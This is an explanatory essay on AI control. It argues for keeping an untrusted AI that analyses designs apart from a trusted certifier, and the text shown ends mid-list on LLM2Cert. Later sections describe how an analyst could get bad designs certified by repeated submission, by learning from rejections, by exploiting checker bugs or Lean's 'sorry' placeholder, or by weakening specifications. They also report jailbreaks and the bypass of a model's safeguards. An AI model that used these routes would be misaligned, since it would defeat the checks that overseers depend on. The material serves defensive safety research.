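# Separating AI that analyses designs for flaws from the trusted component that certifies them safe

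## The two roles and a worked example

Some proposals for using powerful AI safely divide the job of judging a design into two roles. An AI model searches the design for flaws, and nobody needs to trust that model. A separate component, which people have better reason to trust, decides whether the design counts as safe. The design might be a flight controller, a program that handles passwords, the shutdown logic of a chemical plant or another AI system.

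Computer scientists developed versions of this idea in the 1990s and earlier, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and no single paper introduced it. AI safety researchers took it up later. They disagree about what the trusted component should be, and about whether the separation helps at all when the design is itself an advanced AI. But the basic arrangement is much the same in each version, and a few terms are enough to describe it.

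A *design* is a description of a system that someone can examine before using the system. It may describe code, a circuit, a controller, a plan or an AI system. The *analyst* is an AI model that searches the design for vulnerabilities or hazards, but its judgement alone does not count as proof of safety. The *certifier* is the trusted component that decides whether to certify the design as safe, and it may be a program, an AI model or a group of people. It bases this decision on a *certificate*, which is evidence attached to the design that the certifier can check. The strictest kind of certificate is a formal proof, which gives its reasoning in enough detail for a program called a *proof checker* to test whether each step follows the rules.

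A proof of safety also needs a claim to prove. The *specification* states precisely what the design must or must not do. The *world model* describes the surroundings the certificate relies on, such as how fast water can flow into a tank. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a research programme on these two parts plus a "verifier" that supplies the guarantee. By the paper's definition, the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. The paper also gives a way to discount the guarantee for errors in that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. With ε at one in ten thousand and one step a minute, that comes to about 87% for one day.

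The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a certificate to mean what it appears to mean. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to make one as small as they could. Their checker tests proofs that a machine-code program never executes an illegal instruction or touches memory outside its allotted range. Its trusted base was under 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for Java virtual machines of the time. The specification took up 1,865 of those lines, and nearly four-fifths of it described how the processor's instructions work, so most of what a user had to trust was a description of the processor rather than the checking program.

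A certifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. A sound certifier can still accept a true claim about the wrong machine, because soundness does not cover the choice of claim.

### One failure against every case

The analyst looks for *counterexamples*, which are concrete cases in which the design breaks its specification. One is enough to show that the design is unsafe. The trusted component issues a certificate of safety, which has to cover every case that the specification and the world model allow. There may be infinitely many such cases, so no list of successful trials is enough for a certificate, and an analyst that finds no counterexample may have missed one.

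The difference is visible in SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. Each tool receives a program and a property, such as "this program never reads memory it has already released", and supports its answer with a "witness", which a separate program called a validator checks. According to the course slides *Verification Witnesses, SV-COMP, and Test-Comp*, a witness of a violation is valid if at least one of the executions it describes breaks the property. A witness of correctness supplies invariants, which are statements that hold every time the program reaches a given point. Under the scoring rules in Beyer (2024), in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, a tool earned its point for a violation only after a validator had confirmed it.

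*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports 61 verifiers and 16 validators for C programs, and 229,118 witnesses that the verifiers generated for the validators to analyse. Every category had a format for witnesses of violation, but several had none for witnesses of correctness, including memory safety and data races (bugs in which two threads use the same data at once without coordination). This may partly reflect which formats the community has written so far, but it is also consistent with a failing run being easier to write down than a reason why no run fails.

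### The tank

In this example, a tank holds 100 litres. An open inlet valve lets in up to 5 litres per step. People draw water off as they please, so in the worst case the tank loses none. The level starts below 90 litres, and the controller closes the valve whenever the reading it receives is 90 or more. The specification is that the level never goes above 100.

In the first world model the readings are fresh: the controller always receives the current level. A certificate for this case can be very short. It consists of the claim that the level stays below 95, with three facts in support:

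- The level is below 95 at the start.
- If the reading is below 90, the valve may be open, and one step adds at most 5 litres, which leaves the level below 95.
- If the reading is 90 or more, the valve is shut and the level cannot rise.

The certifier checks these facts and accepts. It does not have to simulate the tank, and it does not matter who proposed the number 95.

Now let the readings be k steps old, and write x(t) for the level after t steps. If the valve is open at step t, the reading x(t − k) must have been below 90. From the moment of that reading to the end of the current step, the tank has had k + 1 steps in which to gain water. Therefore

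x(t + 1) ≤ x(t − k) + 5(k + 1) < 90 + 5(k + 1).

If the valve is shut, the level does not rise, so it stays under the same bound. During the first k steps, no reading is old enough, so the controller uses the starting level. At most k steps of inflow have occurred by then, so the bound still holds. Fresh readings give a bound of 95, as before. Readings one step old give a bound of exactly 100, which leaves no margin, but the certifier can still accept the design.

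Suppose the analyst then checks the plant's documentation and reports that readings can arrive two steps late. The bound becomes 105, more than the tank holds. This alone does not show that the tank can overflow, because a bound can be higher than any level the tank can actually reach. But the analyst's report also includes a run in which the levels are 89, 94, 99, 104. At each of the three steps, the latest available reading is no higher than 89, so the valve stays open. The controller receives the reading of 94 only after the tank has overflowed.

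With a threshold of 90, the claim of safety is now false, so a sound certifier will reject every supposed proof of it. The repair is to close the valve earlier. For a threshold T, the argument above gives the bound T + 5(k + 1), which is at most 100 when T is at most 95 − 5k.

| Age of reading (steps) | Bound with threshold 90 | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
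| 2 | 105 | 85 |
| 3 | 110 | 80 |

With the threshold at 85 and readings two steps old, the bound is 100 again. A run that starts at 84 goes to 89, 94 and 99 before the valve shuts. The certifier can accept the new design. The same proof covers fresher readings, since they only lower the bound.

The analyst raised the question of how old a reading can be. A proof checker would not have raised it, because it only compares a proof with a claim. The certifier provided assurance about every run of the repaired design, including runs nobody had thought of, which the analyst's search could not do. Nobody had to trust the analyst to get this far. Three additions confirm the run from 89 to 104, and if the analyst also drafts the proof for the new threshold, the certifier checks that draft like any other.

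The analyst's claim that readings in the real plant can be two steps old depends on the wires and sensors, so engineers have to check it by measurement. If the delay is always shorter than two steps, the lower threshold wastes 5 litres of capacity. If the delay can reach three steps, the new certificate has the same defect as the old one.

The first certificate is still true, because the level does stay below 95 when the gauge readings are fresh. But it does not apply to the real plant, whose gauge can give stale readings.

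### Two real tanks

A gauge can also stick, which is worse than lagging. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the 2005 explosion at an oil depot in Hertfordshire, describes a tank filling with petrol overnight. At 03:05 the level on the control room's display stopped rising, although the petrol kept rising in the tank. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on that reading, so none could sound, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded.

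In the example's terms, k rose by one with every step for two and a half hours. No threshold is safe against that, because 95 − 5k soon falls below zero. The depot had an independent switch that should have stopped the filling, but it needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. Even a flawless proof that the alarms would sound at the right readings would have made no difference. An analyst with access to the maintenance records might have noticed that the gauge had stuck several times since its service that August.

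In *HyPLC*, Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019) examined the control code of a water treatment testbed with two tanks, two valves and a pump. The code doesn't describe how the water behaves, so their tool translated it into a model that combines the controller's decisions with the continuous flow between the tanks. They analysed this model with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous change, and found that the controller was unsafe. For example, with only the first inlet valve open, the first tank could overflow because the code closed the valve at a fixed water level, regardless of how fast water was flowing in. Engineers had set these levels by experiment.

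Garcia and colleagues replaced the fixed level with a rule that closes the valve if the inflow during the next interval would exceed the room left in the tank. For the 100-litre tank with fresh readings, the valve closes above 95 litres, which matches the first row of the table. KeYmaera X proved the new version safe, and the tool translated it back into code for the controller. The new code also let the tanks run closer to their limits than the old code did. This example shows the sequence of counterexample, repair and certificate on real control code, but not the full division of roles, because no AI model took part and one prover produced both the counterexamples and the proof.

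A world model can also stop being accurate after the certifier has accepted the design. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, 2018) derives monitors from a verified model. While the system runs, these monitors compare measurements and control decisions with what the model permits. How much a monitor can detect depends on what it measures. In the tank example, a monitor that measured only the level would miss a frozen gauge, because the reading also stays steady when the tank drains as fast as it fills. The monitor would need another measurement, such as the flow in the inlet pipe.

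### Finding and checking

The division of roles is useful because the certifier usually does not have to be as capable as the analyst. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, explain this for formal proofs. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100. Checking one candidate means reading it through once. For Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, a 300-line program does this in time proportional to the proof's length.

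The finder can use any trick to cut down the search. For instance, splitting one proof of length 2n into two of length n reduces the candidates from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. The checker doesn't need to include any of these tricks. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and conclude that people need to understand only the simple checking code, not the system or its proof.

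The same gap exists outside formal logic. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that return, with each answer, a witness that makes the answer easy to verify. One example is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that every link runs between the groups, as when a teacher splits a class between two rooms so that no two pupils who quarrel share one. If a split exists, the room lists are the witness. Otherwise, the program returns a ring with an odd number of pupils, in which each quarrels with the next. Pupils around the ring would have to alternate between rooms, which is impossible with an odd number. The teacher can therefore confirm that no split exists by checking this ring, without knowing why every class that can't be split contains one.

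In that problem, both answers have short witnesses, which is rare for claims about software safety. McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that many problems have no known natural certifying algorithm. Formal proofs can also be enormous. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, remarks that fully recorded proofs filled the memory of computers in 1972 and that running out of memory is still not difficult. A certifier that requires a proof will also reject some safe designs because nobody has found a proof that they are safe.

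### Where the idea came from

According to McConnell and colleagues, the idea of checking a result instead of trusting the method goes back to al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century mathematician who described a partial check for multiplication. Its modern use in software came partly from a bug that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher found in their own library of algorithms. The bug was in the module that tests whether a network can be drawn flat without crossing lines, and they concluded that such programs should give a proof with each answer.

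Logicians reached the same separation of roles through their work on proof checking. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, describe the system that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived in 1968, which they regard as the first working theorem prover. Under a standard now named after him, such systems should record proofs in full, so that a sceptic can write a small independent program to recheck them. Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s, saved memory by discarding the steps and keeping only the theorems. To make this safe, Milner allowed only one small part of the program, now known as the *kernel*, to create theorems, and only by applying the rules of the logic. The rest of the system then did not need to be small or reliable. As the course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out,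 both designs still require trust, but only in a piece of software and a set of rules that a person can read through. Paulson also warns that the proofs mean nothing if the definitions are wrong, which applies to the tank as well.

Proof-carrying code added an untrusted supplier. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system to run other people's programs at full speed inside its protected core. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program there must attach a proof that the program obeys it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the method in detail. The supplier and the recipient each compute a logical formula from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code is safe. The supplier must prove the formula. The recipient computes the formula itself, so the supplier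 cannot substitute an easier one, and then runs a short program to check the proof.

The recipient does not need to know who wrote the code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof on the way, the check will nearly always fail, and if it succeeds, the altered code is safe too. The recipient still has to trust the checking program and the soundness of the policy. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the scheme to AI: an AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, and people control the specification, with AI's help. The analyst's role is broader than that of Necula's supplier, who only had to satisfy a policy that someone else had written. The analyst can also look for dangers that the policy leaves out, such as the late readings in the tank example.

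Current proposals differ on who or what should do the certifying. Some researchers want a small proof checker, in the tradition of Necula and de Bruijn, and would accept an AI's work only when it comes with a proof. Others would use a separate AI model, which can judge properties that nobody knows how to state formally. Safety engineers generally leave the decision to people, who weigh an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some critics doubt that any such certifier can make the design of an advanced AI safe to accept, however strictly its developers separate the roles. Much of the disagreement is about how well AI can find flaws, whether the certifier can be trusted, and whether the certificate covers the real danger.

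## Why keep finding flaws apart from certifying safety

The tank example shows that finding flaws and certifying safety take different abilities. But one AI model could have both, and could search a design for flaws, repair it and declare the result safe. The arguments against giving it both roles concern trust, incentives, access, secrecy and responsibility. Some are much stronger than others, and combining the roles also has advantages.

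### Trust and incentives

The size of the trusted base is probably the strongest reason for separation. Nobody can read through the billions of numbers in a large language model the way a person can read a 300-line proof checker. If the model certifies its own work, the trusted base includes all those numbers, and using a proof checker instead keeps them out.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies this separation to software built around a language model. On one side of a "trust boundary", the model produces outputs such as claims or proposed actions. On the other side, programs in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker, certify calculations on those outputs. To recheck a certificate, an auditor needs Lean, a standard hashing program and a script of under 100 lines, but not the model's weights, prompts or random seeds. A typical recheck takes less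 than a tenth of a second.

Koomullil also explains why a language model cannot provide the guarantee. Its output is partly random, so if it has any chance of producing an invalid certificate, it cannot guarantee a valid one. Something deterministic has to check the output. The randomness also makes verdicts hard to reproduce, because two runs on the same input differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the chance of output i. A model that approves a design 90% of the time would give different verdicts in 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 18% of pairs of runs. Developers can turn the randomness off, which makes verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct.

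The trusted base shrinks only where the certificate does not depend on the model's judgement. One of Koomullil's certificates proves that a system withholds an answer if too many of its claims conflict with the retrieved documents. In a test on a public set of questions, this check caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of unaltered answers. The proof covers only the arithmetic. It assumes that a language model has correctly judged which documents conflict with which claims, and that the list of claims faithfully represents the answer. Other certificates assume that a rewording preserves a text's meaning, that confidence scores for reasoning steps are not too high, or that repeated samples are independent. No proof can remove these five assumptions, so people have to support them with tests.

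One reason to separate the two roles is to avoid a conflict of interest. If developers reward a model for every design that gains approval, and the same model gives the approvals, training rewards lenient approval as much as better design. A separate certifier removes this problem only if its own rewards do not depend on approvals. An inspector whom the developer pays for each certificate still has the conflict, and two separate AI models may share errors or collude. A proof checker has no rewards, and the validity of a proof does not depend on who wrote it. Incentives therefore matter most when the certifier has to use judgement, which is also when separation does least to solve the problem.

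### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access it needs. An analyst needs to read the design and perhaps run copies of it in isolation, but it does not need the power to sign certificates or install software. A certifier needs the design, the specification and the certificate. It can work without an internet connection or any skill at building attacks.

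Koomullil tested a version of this rule on an AI agent that worked with files in an isolated environment. The agent could only propose actions, and a gate checked each one against written conditions before it was carried out. The underlying model, GPT-5, nearly always ignored instructions planted to mislead it, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs. The gate blocked 12 of them. A simpler filter that used a list of forbidden patterns blocked five, and with no filter all 18 went through. The gate also let through all six destructive actions that the rules allowed.

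The gate missed its target of blocking 95% of the unsafe actions because its conditions had gaps. Six actions got through. Five were deletions that the rules allowed, and the sixth moved a recently changed file, because the conditions for moving files did not cover when a file had last changed. The gate stopped one other deletion. The block rate is very uncertain because there were only 18 actions, chosen by hand. But the failures show that least privilege works only as well as the rules that define what each part may do.

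### Keeping dangerous knowledge confined

A list of vulnerabilities is useful to attackers as well as to the people who repair them, and so is a model that can produce one. Because of this concern, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it for defensive work. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack.

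Anthropic also withheld the details of many unpatched flaws. It published hashes instead, which are short codes computed from the text of a report. Nobody can work out a report from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can confirm that the two match. A hash shows that the text existed when the hash was published, but not that the flaw is real or serious. Outsiders cannot check a counterexample for themselves while its details are secret. Two months later, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the company was still asking for trust without releasing details.

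The confinement was also imperfect. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private chat group gained access to the model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

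In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had lobbied for access for two months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If so, confinement gives defenders some time to make repairs but does not keep the knowledge secret for long.

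The company then released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has safeguards for public use. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported the objection that limiting access puts defenders at a disadvantage. The government lifted the controls after 19 days. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. By October, Anthropic had three tiers of access for security professionals.

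This evidence is about confining an analyst, and very little of it bears on certification. Anthropic restricted who could run Mythos Preview. Its announcement describes finding and repairing flaws, but no procedure for certifying the repaired software. A patch for one flaw does not show that there are no others, and flaws can survive extensive testing. Mythos Preview found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic notes that many partners also use the model to write patches and to check software before release, so they have partly combined the roles of analyst and certifier.

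Confinement can even interfere with certification, because a certificate for a repaired design may reveal the old design's flaws without listing them. Suppose the owner of the tank publishes a proof for a threshold of 85 litres, where the old threshold was 90. Anyone who knows the method can infer that readings may arrive two steps late and that similar plants with a threshold of 90 may overflow. The owner may have to keep the certificate private until those plants have changed their thresholds.

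### Responsibility and separate failure rates

When a certified design fails, separate roles make it easier to find out why. The certifier may have accepted a bad certificate, the specification may have left out the danger, or the world model may have been wrong. Good records also help to find the cause. In Koomullil's file experiment, the gate logged the failed condition, the value that violated it and the agent's proposal every time it blocked an action.

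But dividing the work can also leave a task unassigned. If no engineer is responsible for measuring the delay in the tank's readings, the tank can overflow even if the analyst and the certifier both do their work properly.

Responsibility is also clearer when people know how often each part fails. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that merging safety layers makes it impossible to certify this for each part. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it. Before the robot acts, the first layer checks its plan against the user's intent and the rules. The second uses sensor data to check whether the robot is approved to work in its current surroundings, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits the robot's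 force and keeps it from colliding with people while it moves.

Write U, O and F for the events that the first, second and third layers meet their guarantees. The probability that the robot is safe is then

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O).

This holds whether or not the layers' failures are related. With only the three separate rates, we can still say that P(safe) is at least P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2, which is 97% if each rate is 99%.

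The paper's two propositions rest on three requirements. The check on intent must come before any action, the check on surroundings must use real observations, and the check on movement must use the real movement. The first proposition is that a system with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks a requirement or contains the three stages in hidden form. The second is that merging two stages leaves at least one factor in the product either undefined or impossible to verify separately. For example, a check that runs before the robot has observed the corridor can assume that the corridor is suitable, prepare for the worst or average over possible corridors, but none of these options measures how often the second layer works when the first has worked.

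This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Bensalem and colleagues do not claim that certifying a single layer is logically impossible. A merged system could be just as safe, and testers could still measure how often the whole system fails, but they could no longer break the failures down by layer. The requirements are also open to dispute. Bensalem and colleagues reject worst-case bounds as too conservative for practical use, yet the tank's certificate is a worst-case bound. It is established before the controller starts, covers every run, and reduces capacity by only a few litres.

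Even with three layers, nobody can yet estimate these probabilities properly for agents built on language models. Each step depends on earlier ones, uncertainty adds up across the layers, and several layers may rely on the same model. If developers replace the model, they have to estimate the probabilities again. Bensalem and colleagues accept that, for now, their formulas are a target for certification and not usable certificates.

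Their layers are all runtime checks on an agent, so the propositions do not directly concern an analyst and a certifier, but a similar point applies. Testers can submit designs with known flaws to a separate certifier and count how many it accepts. If one model finds, repairs and approves in a single process, they have no obvious point at which to insert those designs. A low rate of flawed approvals could then mean that the model approves strictly, or only that it was working on easy designs.

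### The case for joining the roles

Analysis and certification can improve each other. When a proof fails, the failed step often suggests where to look for a counterexample, and the counterexample shows what a repair has to change. For the tank, a bound above 100 litres suggests looking for an overflow, and finding one shows that the valve closes too late. The care robot's layers exchange information in the same way. If moved furniture blocks the robot's path, the third layer reports this to the second along with a new map, and the first can request another plan.

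Hand-offs also lose context. If the analyst warns that the tank's readings arrive late but nobody updates the world model, the certifier will correctly accept a proof that assumes fresh readings. A single model that did both jobs would have the plant's documentation available when it wrote the claim.

Koomullil's rough upper estimate, which is not a measurement, is that generating certificates can take 5 to 20 times as much work as producing the answer alone. The framework is therefore meant for uses such as law and medicine, where one mistake can be serious enough to justify the extra work. A slow second stage can also leave known flaws open for longer, because Anthropic reports that the bottleneck in software security is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

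These are good reasons for the two roles to share information, and perhaps tools, but none of them requires giving the analyst a say in the final approval.

### A loop with one-way authority

The usual compromise is a loop in which the analyst sends designs, proofs and counterexamples to the certifier, which returns a verdict and often a reason. The analyst then makes repairs and resubmits. The analyst can never approve a design or change the certifier's rules. If it finds a gap in the specification or the world model, it can propose a change, but someone else has to accept it. Otherwise the analyst could get a bad design through by weakening the claim that the certifier checks. Necula's proof-carrying code also rules this out.

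The danger is that the analyst can keep trying. Suppose the certifier wrongly accepts 1 bad design in 1,000, independently each time. The chance that it rejects all of n bad designs is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 bad designs, this is about 63%.

| Bad designs submitted | Chance of at least one acceptance, error rate 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one acceptance, error rate 1 in 100,000 |
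|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

This can happen even if the analyst is not deceptive. Suppose a task is so hard that only 1 submission in 1,000 is a good design, and the certifier accepts every good design and 1 in 1,000 bad ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, it will on average approve one good design and about one bad one. About half of the certified designs are then unsafe, even though the certifier classifies 99.9% of submissions correctly.

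The calculation assumes that the certifier's mistakes are independent. If they all came together, for example because the certifier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being completely broken from the start, the risk would stay at 0.1% however many designs the analyst submitted. But if the mistakes follow a pattern that the analyst can learn, the risk can grow faster than the table shows, because each rejection helps the analyst choose its next attempt. Detailed reasons for rejection speed up both honest repairs and this kind of search. Developers can treat a long record of rejections as evidence against a design. They can also limit the number of submissions, though a strict limit will cut off some honest repairs.

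A sound proof checker never accepts a proof of a false claim. Its rate of false acceptance is therefore zero, and so is the chance of a false acceptance over n attempts, 1 − 1ⁿ. Even a hostile and very capable analyst making a billion attempts can at worst waste the checker's computing time.

A checker with a bug offers no such protection. It may accept only one bad proof in a trillion, which would hardly matter if proofs arrived at random, but an analyst can study the checker's code and search for the bug. Once the analyst finds a bad proof that passes, the same proof will pass every time. If the bug lets the analyst prove a contradiction, it can use that contradiction to certify any design.

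An ordinary feature can cause the same trouble if the certifier handles it carelessly. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that can replace a missing proof of any claim, and a certificate containing it can still pass the kernel's basic check. Koomullil's audit therefore also lists every assumption behind a proof and rejects the certificate if any is not on an approved list.

Even a perfect checker doesn't stop the analyst from searching for gaps in the specification. In the file experiment, the checker worked correctly but let through five unwanted deletions because the rules allowed five. An analyst that submits a thousand designs to a sound checker will never get a false proof accepted, but it may well find a harmful design that meets the specification.

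## First view: the certifier should be a small proof checker

Some researchers want no other kind of certifier, because a sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many it is given. They think people should accept an AI's design as safe only if it comes with a formal proof, and that a short program people can read should decide whether the proof is valid.

### The case for proof

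Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest form of this case. They assume that some artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at nearly every mental task, will be hostile or in hostile hands. Such an AI could manipulate people's beliefs about a system and fabricate evidence that the system is safe. But it could not prove a false statement, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that proof is the only information people could trust absolutely.

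They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation the axioms permit can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the proof may be far too long for anyone to write. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking every state would count as a proof, but nobody could do it, and there may be no shorter proof. A failed search for a proof is therefore only weak evidence of a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to be confident that it is safe. The argument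 does support the more modest claim that the second is hard to reach without a proof.

Their plan has four steps: discover an algorithm, write a specification, write code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. People keep control of the specification, and AI does most of the rest. The finished program would generally not be a neural network, which they admit is controversial. They argue that networks are good at learning because training can improve them in many small steps, but that ordinary code can run the resulting algorithm just as efficiently. Ordinary code is also much easier to prove things about. Either a language model writes this code directly, or a second AI extracts the algorithm from the trained network's internal workings.

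The extraction is probably the most speculative part of the plan. If it fails for something as complicated as a language model, a proof checker can still check the designs the model produces, but not the model itself. Tegmark and Omohundro partly allow for this, since they would require even an opaque AI to supply proofs that its recommended actions are safe.

They would also build proof checking into hardware. Chips would not run code without a valid proof, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without one. In their example, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and release it from drones. The group would need a proof of safety at every stage and could not get one. But somebody would first have to specify which DNA sequences are dangerous. That is much harder than specifying that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid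 credentials, which is one of their simpler examples.

When they wrote this in 2023, finding the proofs looked like a serious obstacle. An AI system had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems without human help, but proving real software correct still took people an enormous amount of work. They expected AI to change this soon, and more recent results suggest they were right.

### World model, specification and verifier

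Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader framework in which a formal proof is one of several acceptable guarantees. Their formal definition has four parts:

- The *policy*, π, is the AI's rule for choosing an action, given everything it has observed and done so far.
- The world model, m, gives the possible results of each action in each state. It can include several sets of probabilities if the modellers don't know which is right.
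- The specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- The verifier calculates or estimates that number.

The AI counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result is within permitted limits. When the number is a probability of harm, the guarantee takes the form

P(harm, given π and m) ≤ δ for every world model m in an agreed set.

Here δ is the highest risk that society will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public set δ by collective deliberation. In an ordinary proof of safety, the verifier shows that the probability is zero.

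The tank can illustrate a risk bound above zero. With the valve closing at 85 litres, the proof rules out an overflow as long as no reading is more than two steps old. Suppose the engineers' measurements support a world model in which each reading has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being older than that. At one step a minute, a day has 1,440 steps, so the probability of at least one late reading is at most 1,440 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.14%. The certifier can accept this as a bound on the risk of an overflow that day. The bound holds even if late readings tend to cluster, because adding up the probabilities does not require the failures to be independent. But a proof checker can check only the addition, so the one-in-a-million figure has to come from the engineers.

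Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data (0) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | Models with a proof that they simplify physics soundly (4), or a specification that covers every possible world (5) |
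| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | A pool of human judges (1) | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise (3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | Improvised tests (1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever (6) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9), with a proof that people can read (10) |

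For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a limited time and report how much of the system it has not covered. Formal proofs do not need level 10, because people can read the short checking program instead of the proof. The top of the specification scale is more of an ideal than a practical option, because nobody knows how to write down everything people want.

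One system can combine different levels. Engineers might model a sensor very precisely but the people around it only roughly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways a person might behave, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The tank example already does this by letting people draw off as much or as little water as they like. But a very permissive list may rule out almost every useful design.

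Some critics doubt that anyone can formalise enough of the world for this to work. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They would also monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and have a trustworthy backup ready to take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. Another option is to certify a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes the proof easier because it covers fewer steps.

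Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument against relying on tests alone is that testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory, but it does not show that engineers need formal proofs, since bridges became much safer without them. The paper recommends a mixture of methods, including tests that need fewer resources, because nobody knows when the stronger methods will be ready.

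### A barrier certificate, step by step

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, built a working version of much of this framework for systems that move according to known equations. Their safety proofs use *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system, with its sign separating the states that the system can stay among from the unsafe ones. In their sign convention, it must meet three conditions:

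- B(x) ≥ 0 wherever the system may start.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B is rising as the system moves. The slope of B must also not vanish there.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to take B down through zero. But B is always rising at zero, so we know the system can never cross, without having to calculate its path.

If the system moves in separate steps, the third condition becomes that if B(x) ≥ 0 now, then B(x) ≥ 0 after the next step. The proof for the tank with fresh readings fits this form, with B(x) = 95 − x. The starting level is below 90, so B starts above 5. Any level above 100 makes B less than −5. From any level up to 95, the valve rule keeps the next level at or below 95.

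LLM2Cert searches for such a function in a loop:

1. A language model receives the equations, the starting region, the unsafe region and any limits on the controls. It proposes B and, if the system needs one, a rule for the controls.
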